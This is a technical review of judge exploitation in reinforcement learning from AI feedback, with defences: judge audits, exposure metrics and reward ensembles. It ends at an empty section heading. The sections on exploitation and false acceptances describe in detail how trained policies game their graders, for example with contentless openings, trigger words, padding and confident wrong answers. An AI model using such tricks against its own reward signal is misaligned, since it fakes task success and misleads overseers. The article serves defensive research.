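# Defending reinforcement learning from AI feedback against judge exploitation: ensembles, verified labels and geometric regularisation

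## How a policy comes to exploit its judge

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model by having a second language model grade its responses and using the grades as the reward. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of responses and a *reward model* learns from those comparisons to give any new response a single score. Developers use AI grading mainly for tasks without an answer key, such as summarising long documents, because a model can grade far more responses than people could read. But the grader makes mistakes, and a model that trains on its grades for long enough can end up producing the responses that the grader overrates.

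The *policy* is the language model being trained. The *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare responses. The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises, whether it comes from a judge, a reward model or a program that checks answers. The *target quality* is what that score should measure. Researchers can seldom observe it directly, so experiments use a stand-in, such as exact-match accuracy on maths problems. *Judge exploitation* is a rise in the judge's score that comes from the judge's errors rather than from better responses. It is a form of reward hacking, which means gaining reward without doing the intended task.

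### The training loop

Training repeats a cycle. The policy receives a prompt and samples several responses, the judge scores each one, and an update changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The slightly changed policy then responds to the next batch of prompts.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this cycle at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems. Their policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and their judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge graded each response eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. Training updated the policy at every step but left the judge frozen. In the plain version, the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the policy's answers fell.

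Many such runs compute the update with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with the others that the policy sampled for the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty scorers, give the *advantage* of response $i$ in a group of $G$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon}$$

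where $r_i$ is the response's reward and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage sets how strongly training reinforces the response, or suppresses it if the number is negative. A common variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation and keeps only the centred score.

A judge might score four responses to a maths prompt 4, 4, 5 and 9 out of 10. The response that scores 5 is a short, correct solution. The one that scores 9 is wrong, but it is long, restates the problem twice and ends with a confident check of its own result. The mean is 5.5, so the centred advantages are -1.5, -1.5, -0.5 and +3.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 2.06, gives -0.73, -0.73, -0.24 and +1.70, which changes the scale but not the order. The update makes the padded wrong answer more probable and the other three less probable, including the correct one. If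 the judge had given the padded answer a 3, the mean would have been 4 and the correct solution would have had the only positive advantage. One bad score therefore reversed the direction of training on the correct solution, even though the judge gave that solution a 5 in both cases.

Only score differences within a group matter here. A judge that scores every response two points too high does no damage, and one that gives all four responses the same score produces no update.

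Developers often add a cost on how far the policy moves. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible responses, and it is zero when they agree. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, $\hat r$ for the proxy reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before training. The objective with a *KL penalty* is then

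$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

In practice, the penalty can apply to each response separately. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) subtracts $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ from each reward, so a response that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model loses about $2.3\beta$ of reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point but does not make $\hat r$ more accurate.

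A judge's errors can also do harm without any training. In *best-of-K* sampling, the policy produces K responses to a prompt and the user keeps the one the judge scores highest. The policy's parameters don't change, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the policy's own. The usual formula for the KL divergence between the two is $\log K-(K-1)/K$, which is about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms) for K = 1,000. Researchers like best-of-K because it is simple and needs no training run, and much of the evidence on defences comes from it.

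### Why accuracy on ordinary responses is not enough

A judge's accuracy is an average over a set of responses, normally ones that nobody has optimised against that judge. Training shifts the policy's responses away from that set, because each update moves probability towards whatever scored well, including both good responses and ones the judge overrates. On a hard problem, the overrated responses may be much easier to produce than the good ones.

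Suppose a judge always accepts some empty phrase claiming that the answer is correct, and the policy emits that phrase once in 1,000 responses. Testing the judge on the policy's ordinary output would not reveal the flaw, because it lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. But training rewards the policy every time it emits the phrase.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using language-model judges as the only reward in GRPO. The judges compared the policy's answers to maths problems with a reference answer, and the six they measured had balanced accuracies of 0.93 to 0.99 on the policy's own answers. One judge, with an accuracy of 0.979, still accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems and the bare words "Thought process:" on 61%. The policy exploited that judge in all three training runs on hard prompts. The judge's base model was less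 accurate, at 0.933, but it accepted both strings less often, and the policy exploited it in one run of three.

For training to reinforce a flawed pattern, the policy has to sample a response that contains it and the judge has to accept that response. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as the product of its sampling rate and its acceptance rate, scaled to the number of responses per step. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Ranking patterns by acceptance rate alone identified the first exploited pattern in 6 of the 12.

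Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produced these strings by itself, so the researchers planted them in a short round of fine-tuning. In the main runs, the planted strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Control runs without them showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which flaw a policy comes to exploit when several are within reach, but weak evidence about how often an ordinary policy reaches that point.

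The advantage formula gives accepted junk more weight on harder prompts. On a prompt that the policy nearly always fails, a junk response that the judge accepts may be the only success in a group of eight, and its normalised advantage is then about 2.5. If six of the eight succeed, the same response's advantage is about 0.5. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard prompts, which is consistent with this, although their hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources.

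The wrong responses can be convincing. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, against a language-model judge that had no reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at 0.20. This setting was unusually favourable to exploitation because the policies ran with their reasoning suppressed and most of their answers were wrong to begin with, so the judge had many wrong answers it could mistakenly pass.

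### Random and reproducible error

Some errors give the policy nothing to exploit. Let $r^*$ be the correct verdict on a response, 1 or 0, and suppose a scorer wrongly accepts at rate $\rho^+$ and wrongly rejects at rate $\rho^-$, as if by coin toss, whatever the response contains. Gupta and Joshi write the expected reward as

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

The first term is the same for every response, so centring within the group removes it. This leaves the correct signal multiplied by $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. With 20% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, $J$ is 0.7, so training still pushes in the right direction, at 70% of the strength.

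This is why random error mostly slows learning. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped a rule-based checker's rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips in the same work, and under a fixed training budget or a KL penalty, random error can also lower the final accuracy.

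An error is reproducible when it depends on a feature of the response that the policy can produce at will, such as a keyword or a tone. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared reproducible errors with random ones in a controlled experiment. It added errors, one at a time, to a program that checks decimal arithmetic exactly, so no language-model judge was involved. Random flips at rates of 20% and 50% delayed training but had little effect on final performance. A rule that rejected correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the policy could drop the format. A rule that rejected every answer in English only caused a longer delay, because a Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

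False acceptances had a different effect. When the check passed any response containing the word "Certainly", the policy put the word at the front and kept solving the problem. Nearly every response then earned full reward, which left the policy little to learn from, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a clean check. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Along with inserting the word, the policy also began writing the code-like text associated with it, followed by an invented output, and this displaced the arithmetic.

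The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues also tried one check that accepted near misses on both sides of the true value and another that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided check made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, apparently because it gave the policy a consistent direction in which to drift.

Language-model judges tend to make reproducible errors, which repeated sampling does not remove. Averaging eight verdicts from the same judge, as Kenton and colleagues did, reduces the randomness from sampling, but if the judge overrates padded answers, the average will overrate them too.

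### The gold-scorer experiments

The standard picture of how target quality rises and then falls comes from an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how hard one can optimise against an imperfect scorer before it stops helping. Measuring this with human raters would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-K or PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and could measure the policy's gold score at every stage.

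The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, reached a peak and declined. *Overoptimisation* is the stretch after the peak, where the proxy reward still rises while target quality falls. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, and the initial gold score set to zero, two simple curves fitted the data:

$$R_{\text{best-of-K}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

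Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the gain per unit of distance and $\beta$ is the rate at which overoptimisation reduces it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-K peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-K form using data up to K = 1,000, then tested its prediction at K = 60,000.

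In the simple case, independent noise alone cannot produce such a peak. If the proxy equals the gold score $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, each extra point of proxy score brings on average $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ points of gold. This is half a point when the variances are equal, and it is never negative. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy keeps rewarding length well after it stops helping.

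Larger reward models did better. For best-of-K, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was the same for all sizes and only $\beta$ changed. More comparison data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from the same proxy, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-K for a comparable effect, so a KL value that is safe under one method is a poor guide to what is safe under the other.

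Coste and colleagues repeated the design with open models, including a version with a quarter of the preference labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human raters, and found the same rise and decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of the amount of preference data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the peak gold gain grows about as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence one can allow should grow with $\log M$. They checked the law with best-of-K and with a reweighting of sampled responses, not by training a policy, and for the smallest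 proxy a plain $\log M$ fits almost as well.

All of these curves describe learned reward models. A prompted language-model judge may have no set of training comparisons to count, and the fitted constants should not be applied to it.

### The decisions a developer faces

Before training, a developer can test which wrong responses the judge accepts and whether this particular policy ever produces them. If the judge has flaws, the developer can combine several judges, but then has to choose a formula for merging their scores and find out how much their errors differ. Only a different kind of check, such as a program or a critic that argues against the response, can catch an error that all the judges share. Verified labels, which are trusted verdicts from outside the judge, cost more, so the developer has to decide how many to buy and whether to use them to calibrate the judge before training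 or to audit responses during it. Regularisation restricts the training without correcting the judge's errors, through a KL penalty, a limit on the reward or a preference for solutions that are robust to small changes in the parameters. Finally, the developer tests the trained policy with a measure that wasn't used in training, because the judge's score rises whether or not the policy is exploiting the judge.

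## Testing a judge before training: length bias, score saturation and false acceptances

Before training, a developer can test a fixed judge for three common faults. The judge may score longer responses higher than shorter ones of equal quality, which is *length bias*. It may give nearly every response the top score, which is *score saturation*. Or it may accept responses that contain no answer. Each test needs a different sample of responses, but all three should use exactly the same prompt, scale and settings as training.

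Small changes to a judge's prompt can change its scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models score responses from 1 to 5 and changed only the order of the rubric or the labels of the grades, for example from numbers to letters. GPT-4o changed 16% to 28% of its scores, depending on the dataset and the edit, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B changed 28% to 46%. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, so little of this was sampling noise. Testing a judge with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will score with another.

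### Length bias

A positive correlation between length and score doesn't show that a judge is biased, because longer responses are often better. They may cover a case that a short answer leaves out, and an accurate judge would score them higher for that. A correlation near zero doesn't rule out bias either. If quality falls with length in some sample, a judge that overrates length can produce scores that look unrelated to length.

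People also tend to prefer longer responses. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue systems, the measured preference for longer responses was 17.3% among language-model judges and 12.9% among human judges. At most, the 4.4-point gap is the language models' own bias, and even that assumes the human preference is correct.

More data of the same kind doesn't settle the question. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved this for judges that compare two responses. Their model gives response $i$ a quality $\theta_i$ and a marker $x_i$, which is 1 if the response is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The judge prefers response $a$, shown first, to response $b$ with probability

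$$\sigma\left(\theta_a-\theta_b+c\,(x_a-x_b)+\kappa\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $c$ is the bias towards elaboration and $\kappa$ is the preference for whichever response comes first. Add any number $\delta$ to the quality of every elaborate response and subtract $\delta$ from $c$. The two changes cancel in every comparison, so the predicted verdicts stay the same. The data can't distinguish a judge that overrates elaboration from an unbiased judge of elaborate responses that really are better. On 48 sets of real verdicts, the likelihood was equally high for every value of $c$, and 26 times as many comparisons did not change that.

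Showing the judge the same content at two lengths solves this problem. Both versions share one $\theta_i$, so a systematic difference between their verdicts must come from the presentation. When Xu and colleagues added such pairs, the previously flat log-likelihood varied by 172.7 nats, and they could estimate $c$.

The same design works for a judge that scores one response at a time. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of version $j$ of item $i$ and $L_{ij}$ its length in tokens. The regression is

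$$s_{ij}=\mu_i+b\log_2 L_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\mu_i$ is a separate constant for each item, which holds quality fixed, $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error and $b$ is the number of points that the judge adds per doubling of length. If padding stretches the answers from 200 to 560 tokens and the average score rises by 0.6, $b$ is about 0.4. In a training group whose responses run from 200 to 800 tokens, length alone then accounts for a difference of 0.8 points.

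A reasonable first sample is about 100 of the policy's own responses to training prompts, each paired with a padded version. If the score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of their mean is 0.1 points. Another model can write the padded versions, but someone should read a sample of them, because adding a useful explanation changes the quality of a response as well as its length.

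*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) ran a comparative version of this test on five judges, using 50 pairs in which one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other and an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, -0.04 for GPT-4o and -0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so the two negative scores are compatible with no bias unless most of those two judges' verdicts were ties.

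Soumik also included 25 control pairs in which the shorter response was a truncated copy of the longer one. The five judges chose the complete response in 88% to 100% of cases. These controls are worth copying, since a judge that couldn't recognise missing content would also score near zero on the padding pairs.

The effect of padding depends on its kind. Xu and colleagues assembled answers from true and false statements, then added clauses that sounded authoritative but contained no information. GPT-4o-mini chose the padded version in every pair with equal content. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated $c$ of 1.78, which corresponds to choosing the padded answer about 86% of the time when quality is equal and position has no effect. Obvious filler, by contrast, made a response less likely to be chosen. The test sample should therefore contain both kinds of padding, because a judge that passes a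 test using only obvious filler could still be badly biased towards empty elaboration.

A judge's result on one test can't be assumed to hold on another either. Xu and colleagues found the bias strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones, yet their fifteen judges included Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Soumik measured +0.40. The two studies used different pairs, which may fully explain the disagreement.

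Both versions of a response should also have the same formatting. Soumik's judges had a stronger bias towards markdown over plain prose than towards length, up to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on pairs with identical content. If the padded version also gains headings and bullet points, the regression's estimate of length bias will include the effect of the formatting.

A developer who already has pairs of answers in which the better one is known can measure length bias with less work. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) subtracts the judge's accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better from its accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better. A judge that is right on 90% of the pairs where the longer answer is better and 60% of the others has a length bias of +30 points. But the two sets may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to length, so matched versions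 still isolate the effect of length better.

*Penalizing Length* (2025) reported that automatic scorers of translation quality were biased against longer text, so not every scorer favours length. Its audit varied the amount of correct content and the verbosity separately. The paper also cites earlier work in which a reward based on length alone reproduced much of the gain from learned reward models.

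For training, how $b$ compares with the drop in score from a real mistake matters more than the size of $b$ alone. To measure that drop, the developer can insert a single error, such as an arithmetic slip, into each response and record how far the score falls. It is a clear warning sign if padding raises the score more than an error lowers it, because the policy can then gain more reward by adding words than by correcting its work.

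### Score saturation

A judge without length bias may still give the policy nothing to learn from. *GRRM* (2026), a machine translation study, defines the *saturation rate* as the fraction of responses that receive the maximum score.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Correct Is Not Enough*. They trained a planner, a model that writes out its reasoning about a problem, while a second, frozen model turned that reasoning into a program or an answer. Half of the reward came from checking the final output. The other half was a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raised the frozen model's success rate. A trained reward model normally supplied the quality score, but in one comparison they replaced it with a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored the reasoning with a rubric.

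The judge gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 responses sampled during training (95.5%), and its mean score was 0.990 out of 1. The resulting system solved 51.5% of the code benchmark problems, compared with 54.9% when the trained reward model supplied the scores and 52.3% when the reward came from the output check alone. The quality score was only one factor in the reward, so the other factors still provided a training signal, but the judge added nothing useful to it.

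If four responses to one prompt all score 10 out of 10 but one contains a wrong step, the equal scores produce no update, so training does not discourage the error. If each response had an independent 95.5% chance of the top score, about 69% of groups of eight would receive only top scores. The real share would probably be higher, because low scores tend to fall on the same prompts.

Near-saturation can do more harm than complete saturation. If a group's four scores are 10, 10, 10 and 9.8, dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of +0.58 for the first three and -1.73 for the last. Scores of 10, 10, 10 and 2 would give the same advantages. If the 0.2 difference is random noise, the policy gets a full-size update in a random direction. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the advantages are only +0.05 and -0.15.

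The saturation rate therefore needs a second number beside it: the spread of scores within a group, compared with the judge's noise on a single response. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) estimates this noise by scoring versions of a response that mean the same thing, and argues that GRPO suffers when the noise is large relative to the true differences within the group. A simple estimate of the share of within-group variance that reflects stable differences between responses is

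$$1-\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{group}}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{repeat}}$ is the standard deviation of repeated scores for one response and $\sigma_{\text{group}}$ is that of single scores across a group. With 0.4 and 0.5 points, the share is 36%. Stable differences include reproducible errors such as length bias, so this is an upper limit on the useful signal.

The sample should consist of complete groups of responses from the current policy, on 100 or more training prompts, because pooling responses from different prompts can hide groups whose scores are all equal. A high saturation rate may also be accurate, since the policy may solve easy prompts every time. Planting errors in sound responses and scoring both versions can show whether the judge is at fault. A judge that gives both versions the top score is saturated, whatever the policy's true success rate. Han and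 colleagues built their reward model's training data by planting flaws such as a wrong operation, a dropped case or a confusion of units. On held-out maths problems, the model scored the sound reasoning above the flawed version in 99% of pairs, although these flaws came from the same process as those in its training data.

A finer scale helps only if the judge can detect the differences that the extra steps are supposed to record. The judge in Han and colleagues' experiment scored from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, which allows 101 different scores, and it still gave the maximum almost every time. The instability that Li and colleagues measured on a five-point scale also suggests that some of the extra steps would record noise.

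Relative scoring is more likely to work. *GRRM* compared scoring each translation separately with scoring a whole group together and found far more saturation with separate scores. GRPO uses only the score differences within a group, so it loses little when the scores have no absolute meaning. However, a relative judge may still rank responses that are equally good or equally bad, and that ranking may depend on length or formatting. The length biases reported above all came from comparative judgements, so a developer who switches to relative scoring should repeat the length test.

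A developer can also force an update out of a saturated group. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses what happens when $k$ artificial responses with zero reward join a group of $G$ responses that all have reward 1. Each original response then has the advantage

$$A_1(k)=\sqrt{\frac{k\,(G+k-1)}{G\,(G+k)}}$$

which is 0.33 for eight responses and one added zero, and 0.97 for eight added zeros. The paper itself warns that a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance. For a judge with saturated scores there is a more basic objection: all the original responses receive the same advantage, so the update reinforces the wrong ones as strongly as the right ones. Rescaling or bounding the scores doesn't help either, because the differences between the responses are missing from the scores to begin with.

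### False acceptances

A judge should reject some responses whatever the prompt, such as an empty string, a punctuation mark, a generic opening with nothing after it, or a bare claim to be correct. The test should also include fluent answers to different questions, provided they don't happen to match the reference answer. Because the correct verdict is known in advance, the developer needs only a list of such responses and a sample of training prompts, without verified labels.

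Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when a training run failed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared the policy's answers with reference answers. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing short generic openings, which the judge kept accepting.

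The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten contentless responses on five sets of reasoning problems. The table gives each judge's average acceptance rate for these responses, its highest rate for a single response on a single dataset, and its agreement with human verdicts on ordinary answers. Agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

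| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest acceptance | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

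Agreement with people is a poor measure of this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human verdicts almost as often as GPT-4o but accepted contentless responses more than four times as often. An average across responses can also mislead, because a policy needs only one that the judge accepts. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, nearly always rejected most of the ten responses but accepted one of them on 87% of competition problems. Acceptance rates also varied by subject, so the test prompts should come from the training set. Claude 4's rate was under 1% on one general dataset and about 28% on the competition problems.

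The last two rows show judges that Zhao and colleagues retrained. They added 20,000 negative examples to 160,000 labelled verdicts. Each negative example was the first sentence of a model-written solution, labelled "incorrect", and none was one of the ten test responses. The retrained judges almost never accepted the test responses, and their agreement with people stayed high.

However, the added negative examples explain only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM has the same base model as Master-RM-7B and was trained on the same 160,000 verdicts, without the added examples. Its average rate was already 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained base model, so ordinary verifier training accounts for most of the fall in the average. The negative examples mainly reduced the remainder, including the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

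Simpler remedies gave mixed results. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts reduced the average false-acceptance rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, worked well in mathematics, cutting the larger model's rate on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. Its rate was still 50.1% on open-domain questions, where a judge often needs the question to assess the answer.

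A few hundred prompts per response are enough to find large flaws. If a judge accepts a response on none of $n$ prompts, the 95% upper limit on the response's true acceptance rate is about $3/n$, or 0.6% for 500 prompts. A high acceptance rate for any single response is a warning sign, even if the average over the list is low. If the judge gives graded scores, the warning sign is a contentless response that scores higher than the policy's typical real attempt, because training would then reinforce it.

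### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Developers need to know which accepted responses matter for a particular policy. Lyu and colleagues designed their audit to answer this, and their experiment on language-model judges showed that a policy first exploits the pattern with the highest exposure. For the audit, they took one string from each of 14 families of contentless or manipulative responses and measured how often each of seven judges accepted it on 471 maths problems. The judges ranged from xVerify, a small specialised verifier that accepted no string on more than 0.4% of problems, to models that accepted several strings on most problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one string on 84.7% of problems and almost never accepted any other. Acceptance rates for strings within a family could differ from the family's average by up to 67 percentage points, so one string per family is a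 limited test.

In the second half of the audit, the researchers sampled 4,000 responses from the policy and counted how often each pattern occurred. They multiplied each pattern's frequency by the judge's acceptance rate for it and by the 256 responses in each training step to get its exposure, measured in rewarded responses per step. In one run, one pattern appeared in 2.1% of responses and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. Another appeared in only 0.6% of responses and the judge accepted it 90% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. From acceptance rates alone, the researchers would have expected the policy to exploit the second pattern, but it exploited the first. It did so at step 60, within the window of steps 44 to 153 that they had recorded before training.

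In all six such tests, each with two planted patterns, exposure correctly identified the pattern that was exploited first. Acceptance alone identified the wrong pattern in four of the tests, and the policy's sampling rate alone did so in the other two.

Acceptance rates predicted which patterns a policy would exploit at all nearly as well as exposure did. The probability that an exploited pattern ranked above an unexploited one, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for acceptance alone and 0.379 for the judge's ordinary accuracy. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. This threshold came from four of the judges and correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs with the other three. It is specific to this setup and should not be used as a general safety limit.

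Blocking the known flaw was a poor defence. In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the pattern which the policy had exploited before. The policy exploited a different one instead, only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. The prediction for one of these runs failed, and the reason is useful. The pattern with the highest remaining exposure had an acceptance rate of 30%, but the judge already accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary responses. GRPO rewards a response only for beating its group's average, so this pattern had almost no advantage. Let $\hat p_f$ be the rate at which the policy produces pattern $f$, $a_f$ the rate at which the judge accepts it and $q_0$ the judge's acceptance rate for all of the starting policy's responses. A score that allows for the group average is then

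$$\frac{\hat p_f\,(a_f-q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

and it separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, at 0.993.

The same mechanism limits how far ahead the audit can predict failures. Once one pattern fills most of a group, the group's average approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, and another pattern can gain only if the judge accepts it even more often. In all six runs where a second pattern rose after the first, the judge accepted the second more often. Developers should therefore use exposure to anticipate the first failure and acceptance rates to anticipate any that may follow.

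The evidence covers one small policy, maths problems with integer answers, and patterns that the researchers already knew about. Before they planted the patterns, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled responses fell into any of the 14 families.

### Flaws in responses the policy has not yet learned to write

All these tests use responses that the policy can already produce or that someone thought of, but training produces others. A pattern absent from 4,000 samples probably has a rate below 0.075%, which in Lyu and colleagues' runs meant an exposure of at most 0.19. That is reassuring about the first few hundred steps but much less so about a long run, because the policy's sampling rates change with every update. In the six runs with two planted patterns, the winning pattern had already collected rewards at two to three times its initial exposure by the time the researchers counted it as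 exploited.

It is also easy to find flaws that a list of known ones misses. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases similar in meaning to those on their list and found one that GPT-4o accepted on 16% of grade-school maths problems. They also note that their negative examples cover only the openings of solutions, while a policy might learn to end its answers with signs of reflection or self-checking.

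Formal guarantees are limited in the same way. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, measure how far a judge's scores move when edits change a response's form but preserve its meaning, then add calibrated noise to limit the effect of such edits on the scores. They state that the guarantee applies only to the fixed set of responses and the chosen kind of edit, not to unseen ones. It therefore does not cover the new responses that the policy generates at every training step.

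Repeating the tests on responses from saved checkpoints narrows the gap. It can reveal a growing preference for padding, a rising saturation rate or a contentless pattern that has become common. It would not have been enough in Zhou's experiment, where the policy learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Such a solution can be of normal length, contain real mathematical work and receive a different score from its neighbours, so identifying it as wrong takes a verified label or a different kind of check.

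## Combining several reward models into one score

A wrong solution that fools one scorer may not fool another. An *ensemble* scores each response with several reward models or judges and merges their scores into a single reward. If only one member overrates a pattern, the other members' scores lower the reward, and training is less likely to reinforce the pattern. The merged score is still too high if every member overrates it. Most of the evidence on ensembles comes from experiments with learned reward models in 2023 and 2024. There are fewer experiments with several language-model judges inside the training loop, and they are more recent.

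### Members and a common scale

Building an ensemble takes four steps: obtaining the reward models, putting their scores on one scale, choosing an aggregation rule and setting how cautious that rule should be.

Learned reward models need to differ from one another. A developer can fine-tune one pretrained model several times with different random seeds, which change the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Starting from models with different pretraining takes more compute. A developer who uses prompted judges doesn't need to train them and can pick models from different companies.

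The scale matters because a reward model learns from comparisons, and only the difference between two scores affects its training. Adding a constant to all its scores for one prompt changes none of its predictions. One reward model may therefore score the responses to a prompt around 0 while another scores them around 5, even if the two agree perfectly on the ranking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the minimum and the median of such scores are meaningless. Here the minimum would always come from the first model, and the second would have no influence. The mean is safer under GRPO, because subtracting the group's average also removes the constants. To fix the scale, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

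$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\right)^2\right]$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one and $\eta$ a small weight. The term pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero, so the constant is no longer free.

Two prompted judges can also use the same scale from 1 to 10 very differently. If one spreads its scores from 2 to 9 and the other gives nearly everything a 7 or an 8, the first largely decides the average. A simple correction is to subtract each judge's mean and divide by its standard deviation, using values measured once on a fixed sample of the starting policy's responses. Standardising within each training group is riskier, because a nearly saturated judge that scores a group 10, 10, 10 and 9.8 would have as much influence as a judge that detects real differences.

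### The aggregation rules

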